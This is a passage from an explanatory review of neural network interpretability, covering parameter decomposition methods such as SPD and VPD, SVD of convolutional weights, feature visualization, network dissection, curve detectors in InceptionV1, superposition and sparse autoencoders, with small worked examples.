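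The difficulty is worse if features are in superposition. A feature spread over many channels does not correspond to any single weight, and each weight contributes to several features. Splitting the kernel into individual entries would then be the wrong way to divide it, even with an accurate label for every channel.

### Singular vectors of a convolutional layer

A standard way to divide a matrix into larger pieces than single entries is the singular value decomposition (SVD). Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, applied it to convolutional layers. They wrote out each kernel as one row of a matrix, so that a layer with $d$ kernels, each covering $c$ channels and $k$ by $k$ positions, becomes a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $ck^2$ columns. The SVD rewrites this as

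$$W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each $v_i$ is a pattern that may occur in a patch of the layer's input. The singular value $s_i$ measures how strongly the layer amplifies that pattern, and $u_i$ is the mixture of output channels that receives the result. The patterns are perpendicular to one another, and so are the mixtures.

One could instead use a larger matrix that represents the convolution of an entire image and repeats each kernel at every position. For the first layer of VGG-16, this matrix has about 151,000 singular values, compared with 27 for the smaller one. To choose between them, Praggastis and colleagues used a statistic, computed from the singular values of all layers, that had predicted networks' test accuracy in earlier work. With the smaller matrix, which has one row per kernel, a straight-line fit to this statistic explained between 81% and 99% of the variation in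 accuracy within three families of ImageNet classifiers, compared with at most 12% for the larger matrix. The smaller matrix therefore seems to capture something about how well a network has trained, but this doesn't establish that any particular pattern has a meaning.

To do that, they had to look at images. In a small network trained on MNIST digits, they recorded which patterns had strong average responses to most images of a digit. Ten patterns in the second convolutional layer met this criterion, six of them for all ten digits. Of the other four, one responded to large black regions, especially just to the left of something white, and another to patches with more white and narrow black bands at the edges. In the next layer, the patterns with the largest singular values produced synthesised images with recognisable shapes, including an S-curve and a figure eight. In VGG-16 trained on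 small photographs, the images for living things had softer edges than those for vehicles.

These descriptions are plausible, but Praggastis and colleagues did not ask other people to label the patterns, and they did not remove any to see what the network would lose. They also warn that summing responses over the whole image, as they did when synthesising pictures, can spread out a signal that is concentrated in one place in real images.

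There are also mathematical reasons to doubt that singular vectors are the right parts. The two kernels of the four-pixel network form the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second row is the negative of the first, so the SVD has only one nonzero term, with a singular value of 2 and a pattern proportional to (−1, 1). It merges the rising and falling detectors into a single detector of brightness differences because it doesn't take into account the ReLU that follows, which is all that makes them different. The SVD is also sensitive to rescaling. Multiplying the rising kernel by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 raises the singular value from 2 to about 14.2 without changing the function. Ranking patterns by singular value, as Praggastis and colleagues do, therefore depends partly on the scale the kernels happened to have after training.

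An SVD also can't find more patterns than the matrix has rows or columns, whichever is smaller. If a layer squeezes five features into two dimensions, the SVD finds at most two patterns, so it can't recover all five features. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, used this argument to motivate a different kind of decomposition, in which the number of parts can exceed the matrix's dimensions and parts are judged by their effect on the output.

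### What a better split would have to satisfy

All of a network's weights together form one long vector. Braun and colleagues proposed splitting this vector into a sum of vectors of the same length, called parameter components, each of which carries one mechanism. In their example, a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved might belong to many neurons in several layers, but together they would form one component. Removing that component should change the output on inputs where the network uses the fact and leave it unchanged on all others.

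In its latest version, described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the approach has four requirements:

- The components sum to the network's weights.
- On any one input, the network needs as few components as possible.
- One can remove any combination of the other components, wholly or partly, and the output stays the same.
- Each component is simple.

The four-pixel network is small enough to split by hand:

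$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two terms are the rising and the falling kernel, and they sum to the original matrix. Where brightness rises from one pixel to the next, the network needs only the rising kernel. The falling kernel gives a negative result there, and scaling it by any number from 0 to 1 never makes it positive, so the ReLU outputs zero however much of the kernel one removes. Each term is also about as simple as a matrix can be, because it is rank-one, meaning the product of one column and one row.

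The requirement about combinations rules out components that merely cancel each other. Suppose someone adds two more components, one that adds five times the left pixel to the rising channel and one that subtracts it again. The sum of all the components stays the same, and removing both new ones has no effect, so they would pass a test that removed all the supposedly unneeded parts together. But removing only one of them ruins the score.

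*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives a more extreme example. Someone could invent one component for each training example that produces the right output on it, then add a remainder so that everything sums to the original parameters. This would reproduce every output perfectly using only one component per input, but it would be a lookup table, unrelated to how the original network works. Switching on parts of the other components as well would reveal the problem, because the output would then be wrong.

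The same requirement makes it possible to combine explanations. If one set of components accounts for the output on one image and another set accounts for the output on a second image, the two sets together should still account for both. Otherwise, separate explanations for each image could not be combined into an explanation of the network.

### Three ways of finding the components

Nobody can write down a trained network's components by hand, so the methods find them by optimisation. They start with arbitrary components and adjust them until they approximately satisfy the requirements.

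Braun and colleagues published the first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. For each input, they run the original network and use gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. They then add up only the $k$ components with the highest estimates, run the network with the sum as its weights, and adjust the components to bring its output closer to the original's. Throughout, one penalty keeps the sum of all components close to the original weights, and another discourages components that involve more directions or layers than necessary.

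They tested this on toy networks whose mechanisms were known in advance. One network stored 40 features in 10 dimensions, and the components they found pointed in almost exactly the right directions (an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 is perfect) but were about 6% too small. Another network had to compute 100 separate functions with only 50 neurons, and the method found a component for each function. Removing half of the components barely changed the output when the ones responsible for the current input were kept, but the error rose sharply when the removed half included those components. Some components also helped compute a second function, and this happened more often when the 50 neurons were spread over two layers.

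This method was too expensive for anything much larger, since every component takes up as much memory as the whole network. It was also sensitive to the choice of $k$, which nobody knows in advance for a real network, and gradients can be a bad estimate of what would happen if a component were missing. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all of these problems in June 2025. They split each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents:

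$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

As in the SVD, $v_c$ is the pattern the piece reads from its input and $u_c$ is what it writes to its output. But the patterns don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million weights, whereas one subcomponent has 3,840 numbers. A mechanism that needs several subcomponents, or spans several layers, has to be assembled from its subcomponents afterwards.

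Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced the gradient estimates. They trained small auxiliary networks to predict each subcomponent's causal importance $g$ for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $g$ is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays in place. If $g$ is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, so the subcomponent may be missing, present or anywhere in between. The masked network still has to match the original output, and a penalty pushes every $g$ towards zero. The auxiliary networks can therefore afford to give a high importance only to subcomponents that the network really uses. With this method, Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones, and the components no longer came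 out too small.

Random masks check only a sample of the possible combinations. When thousands of unneeded subcomponents are each scaled by a different random amount, their effects may largely cancel out, and a bad combination can go unnoticed. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which the interpretability company Goodfire published in April 2026, keeps the random masks but adds an optimiser that searches for bad combinations. The optimiser adjusts the masks of the supposedly unneeded subcomponents to make the output as wrong as possible, and training then changes the subcomponents to reduce the error.

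VPD also has a new penalty, and the four-pixel network shows why it's needed. The matrix of its two kernels is rank-one, so a single subcomponent could replace both. The network would then need one subcomponent for each pair of neighbouring pixels, no more than when the kernels are separate. The requirements about sums, sparsity and removal therefore don't favour either version. Goodfire's team saw signs of this merging in practice, in subcomponents that seemed to have two unrelated functions depending on whether their input matched the pattern positively or negatively.

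The penalty on a subcomponent grows faster than the number of data points on which the network needs it. In its simplest form, the penalty is $n\log_2(1+n)$ for a subcomponent needed on $n$ data points. The row 1, 3, 2, 0 has one rise and two falls. If each pair of adjacent pixels counts as a data point, the penalty is 3 × 2 = 6 for the merged subcomponent and 1 + 3.17 = 4.17 for the two separate ones, so it favours handling rises and falls separately. The team don't claim that this is the best definition of simplicity, and they regard finding a general one as an open problem.

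### Results on a small language model

The largest test so far used a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The model is a transformer, which processes text with attention layers and ordinary layers of neurons and has no convolutions. Goodfire's team left out the weights that convert words to vectors and back, so they decomposed 24 matrices with about 28 million weights. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were used. At each position in a text, the model needed an average of 205 of these, or roughly 2%.

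Many of VPD's subcomponents were easy to describe from the text that activated them. One responds to the word "it" and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "or". To compare VPD with other methods on interpretability, the team gave a language model several texts that activated a part and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. After the team discarded very low importance values, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way. A transcoder is a separate, wider layer trained to imitate one of the model's layers with only a few units active at a time.

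How well the subcomponents reproduce the model depends on how many are switched on. The table gives their prediction error (lower is better) and the share of its training the original model needed to reach the same error.

| What is switched on | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
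| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Together, the subcomponents accurately reproduce the weights. But the short description, which uses about 205 subcomponents per position, performs only as well as the model did after about an eighth of its training. The differences in error look small because language models improve most early in training, but the more interesting mechanisms may develop later.

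One case study shows why the adversarial masks matter. The model had to predict a closing angle bracket, and gave it a probability of 0.547. Removing one group of attention subcomponents from the original model reduced this to 0.015, so the group was important. But when all the supposedly unneeded subcomponents were switched off, removing the group left the probability close to 1. Someone who had studied only this reduced version would have concluded that the group was irrelevant. With adversarial masks, removing the group reduced the probability to 0.021, close to the result in the original model.

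The decomposition does not fully meet its own standard, however. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of masks, 25.3 after 160 steps and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents completely change the output. The team argue that perfect robustness would be the wrong aim, because a thorough search can always exploit small amounts of noise in inactive parts. This seems reasonable, but they don't know how much robustness is enough for separate explanations to be combined.

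VPD's clear lead over transcoders also depended on a difference in training objectives. When the team replaced the model's four layers of neurons with each method's reconstruction, VPD did less damage for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. But they had trained VPD to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer separately. When they gave the methods matching objectives, the clear lead disappeared, although VPD's performance held up better than the transcoders' when they were tested on an objective they had not been trained on.

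VPD has a clearer advantage over transcoders in that the number of parts it finds depends less on how many the researcher allows. A bigger transcoder dictionary tends to divide one broad feature into several narrow ones, which raises the count. When Goodfire's team ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of available subcomponents, between 6,500 and 7,000 were in regular use each time. If the number of parts doesn't depend on the researcher's settings, it's more plausible that the parts belong to the network.

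Another test of the parts is whether they can be used to change the model. The team found a subcomponent that activates on the first character of emoticons, such as a colon used as a pair of eyes. Without any further training, they changed its output so that the model continued with the letter "o" to make a surprised face. They compared this edit with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the weights. A LoRA trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the edit on the surrounding text but more on text in general, while one trained on 947 examples did better than the edit on both. The team chose the emoticon task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to it, so this is a favourable case. The edit still shows that they understood this subcomponent well enough to change its effect as intended, which a plausible label alone would not show.

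Even with a perfect set of subcomponents, the calculations that connect them would still need explaining. The team traced which subcomponents influence which others on particular texts, but they acknowledge that this doesn't explain how the nonlinear functions between them turn inputs into outputs. In terms of Lipton's condition, they have replaced parameters that nobody can explain one at a time with larger parts that people can often describe, which would be an improvement if the descriptions are right.

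### Has anyone done this with a convolutional network?

No published work appears to apply the attribution-based, stochastic or adversarial method to a convolutional network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* mentions vision models only as future work.

The matrix that Praggastis and colleagues used, with one row per kernel, could be split into rank-one subcomponents like any other, so there is no obvious mathematical barrier. Each $v_c$ would be a small pattern across the incoming channels, in effect a new kernel, and each $u_c$ would be the mixture of output channels it feeds. Because the network applies the same weights at every position, a subcomponent might be needed in only some parts of an image, much as a subcomponent of the language model is needed for only some words. Experiments would have to show whether a trained image classifier divides into parts that are rarely needed,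 and whether people could understand them.

The nearest thing to such an experiment is *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, in which Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) used a related method. For each input, they measured how a small change in each weight would move the output towards or away from the output for another, randomly chosen input. They then looked for directions in parameter space, which they call subnetworks, such that a few of them could approximately reconstruct these measurements for any one input. The directions don't have to sum to the weights, so the method describes what the network is sensitive to but doesn't show how to divide its weights completely.

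The method did well on toy networks. One of them had to compute ten mixtures of ten inputs with a hidden layer of only five units. Its subnetworks corresponded to single inputs, and the coefficients read off from them closely matched the true ones ($r^2$ = 0.92). In other toy networks, shifting the weights along one subnetwork mainly changed the outputs that subnetwork was supposed to affect.

Chrisman and colleagues then applied the method to one block in the middle of MobileNetV3-small, a compact convolutional image classifier. They looked for 100 subnetworks, but 40% were dead, meaning the reconstruction never used them. The rest reconstructed the measurements with an error of 23%. Judging by the images each subnetwork affected most, some were related to certain animal faces, colours, backgrounds or objects. But many were hard to interpret, more so than in a small language model where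 the reconstruction error was higher, at 40%. Chrisman and colleagues suggest that the subnetworks may pick out shapes that aren't obvious in whole images, and that marking the relevant pixels might help.

This quick trial used little computing power, hardly any tuning and fairly arbitrary settings, and did not include a test of how changing the classifier along any of the subnetworks affects it. The trial is too limited to show that convolutional parameters resist decomposition, but it is also only weak evidence that they can be decomposed. The much stronger results on text can't be assumed to hold for images.

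### Networks built to be read

Another approach is to build a network whose weights are easier to interpret. In an ordinary network, the ReLUs make it very hard to tell from the weights alone how a change in an early layer will affect later ones. χ-nets ("chi-nets") replace functions like the ReLU with operations that stay easy to analyse when layers are stacked, so one can compute exactly how any part of the weights interacts with any other, for all inputs at once.

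Multiplication is an operation of this kind, and a simplified version of the idea works on the four-pixel network. If each ReLU is replaced by a square, the score becomes three times the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$3x_1^2 + 6x_2^2 + 6x_3^2 + 3x_4^2 - 6x_1x_2 - 6x_2x_3 - 6x_3x_4.$$

This one formula covers every possible row of pixels, where the original network needed eight. Its coefficients also show directly that only neighbouring pixels interact, with a coefficient of −6. But it is a different function, because squaring treats a rise and a fall alike, whereas the original network gave rises twice the weight. Further terms could bring back some of that difference, but no formula with a finite number of sums and products can exactly reproduce the sharp bend of a ReLU.

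χ-nets have been demonstrated on a three-layer model that reads house numbers in photographs. The model's most important interactions between pixels and digits were pictured from its weights alone. Directions in the weights can also be ranked by their effect on the final output, as the SVD does for a single matrix. Because this analysis doesn't require running the model on any images, it avoids a weakness of every method that relies on examples, which can miss anything the network has learned but doesn't use on the chosen images.

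The developers maintain that χ-nets are as expressive as ordinary networks, but that doesn't show they are as accurate, because training may fail to find a good function among those a network can represent. Recognising house numbers is also an easy test, with only ten digits to tell apart, so success there is weak evidence of how χ-nets would compare with ordinary networks on ImageNet's thousand categories. Since a χ-net must be trained from scratch, it doesn't help anyone interpret the weights of an existing classifier such as InceptionV1.

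## Observing trained networks: what convolutional features respond to

Interpreting a kernel beyond the first layer requires knowing what its incoming channels respond to, which is seldom clear from the weights alone. Researchers therefore feed images to a trained network and look for what the images that activate a channel have in common. They have studied InceptionV1 most closely. Its units have short names, such as 3b:379 for unit 379 in layer mixed3b.

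### Synthesising an image for one unit

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start with an image of random noise and calculate how a slight change in each pixel would affect a chosen unit's activation. They change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, then repeat this for 2,560 steps. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. One way to write the goal is

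$$x^{*}=\arg\max_x\Big(\sum_{i,j} a_k(i,j)-\lambda R(x)\Big)$$

where $a_k(i,j)$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $R(x)$ is a penalty on unnatural images, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Replacing the sum with a class score gives a picture of the class instead. The score before the softmax gives better pictures than the probability, possibly because the easiest way to raise a probability is to lower the scores of the other classes.

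The penalty can change a channel's "preferred image" even though the channel itself stays the same. In the four-pixel network, if pixels can take any value from 0 to 1, the row that most activates the rising channel is 0, 1, 0, 1, which has two full rises. A single clean edge, 0, 0, 1, 1, has only one. Someone who saw only the winning row would conclude that the channel detects stripes. Subtracting the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels lowers the stripes' score to 2 − 3 = −1 and the clean edge's to 1 − 1 = 0. The new winner is the smooth ramp 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, with a score of 0.67.

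In a real classifier, optimising without any constraint produces noise and fine repeating patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't occur in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert don't fully understand why, though pooling and convolutions with a stride above 1 seem to contribute. They group the remedies into three families:

- Frequency penalties discourage differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at each step. As with the ramp, they also suppress genuine edges.
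- Transformation robustness means shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up.
- Learned priors restrict the search to images that a separate model of natural images can generate. The results look the most like photographs, but it becomes hard to tell which details come from the classifier and which from the other model.

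Their own pictures rely on random transformations and on optimising the image in spatial frequencies instead of pixels. They can't tell whether using frequencies only speeds up the search or also favours some images over others. A feature visualisation is therefore evidence about the network and the regulariser together.

### Checking the picture against photographs

An alternative to synthesising an image is to search the training set for the photographs that activate a unit most. These show how the unit behaves on real images, but not which part of the image matters. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate 3b:379 are of clocks, so the unit might respond to clocks, to dials or to any curve. A synthesised image helps because everything in it is there to raise the activation, and the one for 3b:379 contains a curve but no clock.

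A synthesised image has the opposite weakness, because it shows one extreme case and can miss other things the unit responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert deal with this by synthesising several images at once and adding a term that rewards differences between them. For unit 143 of mixed4a, a single image had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The varied set included images without eyes, so fur seemed a better description. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. But the extra term can introduce irrelevant details, including eyes, so the photographs are still needed as a check.

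Applying the method to every channel gives a rough picture of the whole network. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a blog post on the same work, describes a progression from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects.

### Matching units to labelled regions

Interpreting pictures one unit at a time is slow, and two people can describe the same pictures differently. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the labelling of units in *Network Dissection*. They combined five existing datasets into one called Broden, which contains labels for 1,197 concepts (colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes). Most labels apply to individual pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to whole images.

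For each unit $k$, Bau and colleagues find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. On each image, they enlarge the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and mark the region above that level. They then compare the marked region $M_k$ with the region $L_c$ that carries label $c$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum |M_k\cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k\cup L_c|}$$

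This score, called intersection over union, divides the number of pixels in both regions by the number in at least one of them, with both sums taken over the dataset. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.04. If several concepts pass this threshold, the unit gets only the label with the highest score, so the method does not identify polysemantic units.

The threshold is low enough that a unit can count as a dog detector even if four-fifths of what it marks isn't dog. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, 3,000 pixels are labelled "dog", and 200 pixels are in both groups. The unit's score is 200/3,800, or about 0.05, which is above the threshold. But the 0.5% cut-off limits the scores of even good detectors. If sky covered 5% of all pixels, a unit that marked nothing but sky could score at most about 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number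 of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

They also asked people to judge the labels for units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. An earlier study had collected people's descriptions of these units, and a unit counts as interpretable in the table if raters accepted its description. The last two columns show how often raters accepted the human descriptions and the automatic labels for the interpretable units.

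| Convolutional layer | Interpretable units | Human labels accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

About three-quarters of the units in the last layer were interpretable by this standard. The automatic labels were less reliable. Some errors occur because Broden has no word for what a unit responds to. One unit that people described as responding to "horizontal lines" was labelled "crosswalk".

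A longer paper by the same team, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), breaks these counts down by type. In the first layer, 55 of the 57 interpretable units responded to colours or textures, while 114 of the 194 in the fifth layer responded to objects.

Zhou and colleagues then compared architectures by the number of different concepts detected in the last convolutional layer. ResNet came first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The ranking may partly reflect layer size, because VGG came first in concepts per unit. They also tripled AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units, simplified its output stage, and found many more concepts at almost the same accuracy. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few concepts.

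A network's features also depend on its task and how it is trained. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than those trained on objects, probably because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects. A network trained to colour in grey images, which never received colour as input, had almost no colour detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of detectors.

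Labels can also suggest more than the evidence supports. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an object classifier on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept their labels. The labels of the others often changed to something of similar colour or texture, and one changed from white dogs to waterfalls. That unit may have responded to something pale and streaky all along, and "dog" may have been the best label available among photographs of objects.

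### Rotating the axes

Treating single channels as parts makes sense only if their directions are special. An influential earlier study found that random combinations of units are just as interpretable as the units themselves. If that is true, labelling individual units would be rather arbitrary.

Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the axes of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. With only two units, $A$ for fur and $B$ for wheels, a rotation of 45 degrees would replace them with

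$$\frac{A+B}{\sqrt 2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{B-A}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Fur and wheels would now each activate the first of these. No information is lost, since one can recover $A$ and $B$ from the new values. The rest of the network could undo the rotation and give the same predictions. In AlexNet, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 units and measured the new combinations against Broden as usual. The combinations detected 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units.

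In the longer paper, Zhou and colleagues also compared accuracy by retraining the network's final layers from scratch, once on the original activations (51.9%) and once on the rotated ones (51.7%). Two networks can therefore do a task about equally well even when one has far fewer readable units than the other.

This is good evidence that the units of a convolutional network are better candidates for meaningful parts than arbitrary directions are. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had the milder impression that random directions often look interpretable, but less often than single units do. However, being better than random directions is only weak support for choosing units, because some other set of directions might be better still.

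### The three claims of *Zoom In*

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, went well beyond labelling. They made three claims about neural networks, which they called speculative:

- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions in a layer's activations, often single units, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
- Weights connect features to form circuits, which people can study and understand too.
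- Analogous features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

The claim about circuits is most directly relevant to the parameters, because it implies that people can interpret the kernels in later layers once they have labelled the units.

Olah and colleagues based the claim about features on thousands of hours of examining units, mostly in InceptionV1. They acknowledge that many researchers doubt it. A unit that seems to detect dogs might instead respond to a texture that usually appears with dogs, and the few photographs that activate it most wouldn't distinguish the two possibilities. To help resolve this disagreement, they chose a feature that is easy to draw.

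### Curve detectors

Ten units in mixed3b each respond to curves at a particular orientation, with a radius of roughly 60 pixels. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) synthesised images for these units, and every image contained curves, even when they added a term that rewarded variety. This suggests that the units don't respond about equally to several unrelated things.

Images that produce extreme activations might be unrepresentative, so Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated unit 3b:379. His categories were curves in the unit's preferred orientation, imperfect curves, curves in a clearly different orientation, and images without curves. The patches that activated the unit most strongly were reliably curves, and curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation gave the most negative values before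 the ReLU.

The results for weak activations are less clear. The unit is active on about 11% of patches, usually only weakly. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of its total activation. *Curve Detectors* attributes much of the remaining 45% to labelling errors, because many of the patches involved contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

The main support for this is a set of pictures synthesised from the activations that contributed to the unit's response. Those activations come largely from simpler curve and line detectors in the previous layer, so the pictures would probably contain curves even if the explanation were wrong. The explanation may well be right, but counting disagreements in the unit's favour makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

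Artificial images avoid the labelling problem. Cammarata and his co-authors drew curves of every orientation and many radii, and some of these drawings raised a curve detector's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Changing the colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference. Straight edges and angles produced weaker responses, though the response to angles grew as they became rounder. When the team rotated photographs that activated one curve detector, its response weakened and the detector for the next orientation responded more strongly.

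The same drawings showed gaps, two of them large, in the range of orientations the ten units covered. They also showed that barely visible changes in a curve's angle or radius could move a unit's activation by several standard deviations. "Detects curves" is therefore a good summary of what 3b:379 does, but it isn't enough to predict the unit's exact activation.

The weights provide a different kind of evidence. A simple curve detector in one layer connects to a curve detector in the next through a five-by-five grid of weights. When the two have the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, surrounded by small negative weights and zeros. The later unit therefore responds when the earlier one detects a matching piece of curve at each point along the arc. Connections from detectors of the opposite curve are negative along the arc. For a detector of a rotated curve, the pattern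 of weights rotates with it.

This is the clearest case so far of convolutional weights that come close to Lipton's condition. Each number in the grid has an understandable role, provided one knows what the two units respond to. As expected, units in later layers that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other shapes that involve curves. The account was also detailed enough for Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) to build a replacement by hand in *Curve Circuits*.

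In this part of InceptionV1, a one-by-one convolution usually comes before the five-by-five one. Olah and colleagues simplified the analysis by multiplying the two sets of weights together, which ignores the ReLU between them. They also mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. Studying ten units took months, though the team had expected to need a week, but they say they understood the basics at first glance and spent most of the time confirming and refining that understanding.

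### Dogs, cars and other networks

Curve detectors sit early in the network and are almost as simple as edge detectors, but Olah and colleagues describe similar structures for more complex features. InceptionV1, which has to distinguish more than a hundred breeds of dog, has separate units over several layers for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. Each group has negative weights to the other. A later unit receives positive weights from both groups, so it responds to a head facing either way. A cruder network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, without representing which way the head was facing.

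A unit in mixed4c responds to cars. Its inputs include units for windows, car bodies and wheels, and their positive weights are laid out like a car, with windows towards the top and wheels at the bottom. Someone who knew only the labels of the input units could probably guess from these weights what the output unit responds to.

There is less evidence for these two circuits than for curves. It is harder to draw artificial dogs and cars in which only one property varies, although one could render a 3D model of a dog's head from different angles. *Zoom In* relies mainly on synthesised images, photographs and weights. Olah and colleagues consider synthesised images and photographs together to be quite strong evidence already. Their view is reasonable for the main thing a unit responds to, but less so for rare or weak responses, as the long analysis of 3b:379 showed.

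The claim that features recur across networks had the least support in 2020, and Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal. They had found both curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of a boundary and smooth areas on the other, which helps to locate the edge of an object against a blurred background. Few people would have predicted this feature, so finding it in several networks is more impressive than finding curve detectors.

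*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) notes that researchers had already found curve detectors in the animal visual cortex. Hu and colleagues (2020) cite work showing that neurons in V4, one area of that cortex, can be selective for how sharply a contour curves and in which direction. These are all fairly simple visual features, though. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet three more times from different random starting weights, they got similar numbers of detectors, but that doesn't show that the same detectors formed each time.

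### Units with several meanings

Many units respond to unrelated things. In InceptionV1, unit 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues rule out the possibility that it detects a subtle property shared by cats and cars, because images synthesised to activate the unit separately show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

The ambiguity multiplies when two such units connect. If each has five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine separately.

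The car detector suggests how such units arise. Layer mixed4c has a unit that responds just to cars, but the next layer has no equivalent. Instead, the car unit connects to several units that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it saves units and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

The network had separated cars from dogs before it mixed them again. This is informative because a polysemantic unit could also result from a network never separating them. It is only one example, but it suggests that trained networks do what Anthropic's toy model did.

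### Sparse autoencoders

The parts don't have to be channels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" for any function that turns the network's input into a single number, which includes directions across several channels. The difficulty is finding the right directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns them from recorded activations. If $a$ is the list of all channels' activations at one position, the autoencoder approximates it as

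$$a\approx \hat a = b+\sum_i f_i(a)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(a)$ is how strongly that feature is present, and $b$ is a constant. There are usually several times as many features as channels. A standard loss function, which training makes as small as possible, is

$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(a)\,\lVert d_i\rVert.$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which favours descriptions that use few features. It includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every $f_i$ and doubling every $d_i$, much as one can rescale a kernel and its output weight.

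The earlier example of superposition, in which two units hold three features at 120 degrees to each other, shows why the penalty helps. Suppose the feature with direction (−0.5, 0.87) is present at strength 1. An autoencoder that has learned the three directions needs only one of them to describe this activation, so its penalty is $\lambda$. An autoencoder that uses the axes of the two units needs amounts of 0.5 and 0.87, so its penalty is 1.37$\lambda$. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training with the penalty favours the three directions.

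Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to five early layers of the network, taking activations from ten positions in each ImageNet image. In the part of mixed3b that contains the curve detectors, the autoencoder had eight times as many features as there were channels. Some of its features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others filled several gaps in the original family by responding to curves at orientations for which no unit existed. Gorton tested these features with the same kind of artificial curves that Cammarata's team had used.

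This is strong evidence for superposition, because the known curve detectors had implied that the missing ones should exist, and the autoencoder found them without any information about curves.

Gorton also looked at units that had seemed to have more than one meaning. A unit that responded to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, split into a general boundary feature and a fur boundary feature. A unit that responded to curves at two very different orientations split into two single-curve features and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected the third feature was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a larger $\lambda$. In these, the double-curve feature was weaker and the single-curve features were stronger.

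That is what one would expect if Gorton's suspicion is right, but it also means the parts depend on a number the researcher chooses. Gorton describes the work as a very early report and gives examples rather than a systematic count, so it doesn't show what share of polysemantic units can be split this way.

### Features and branches

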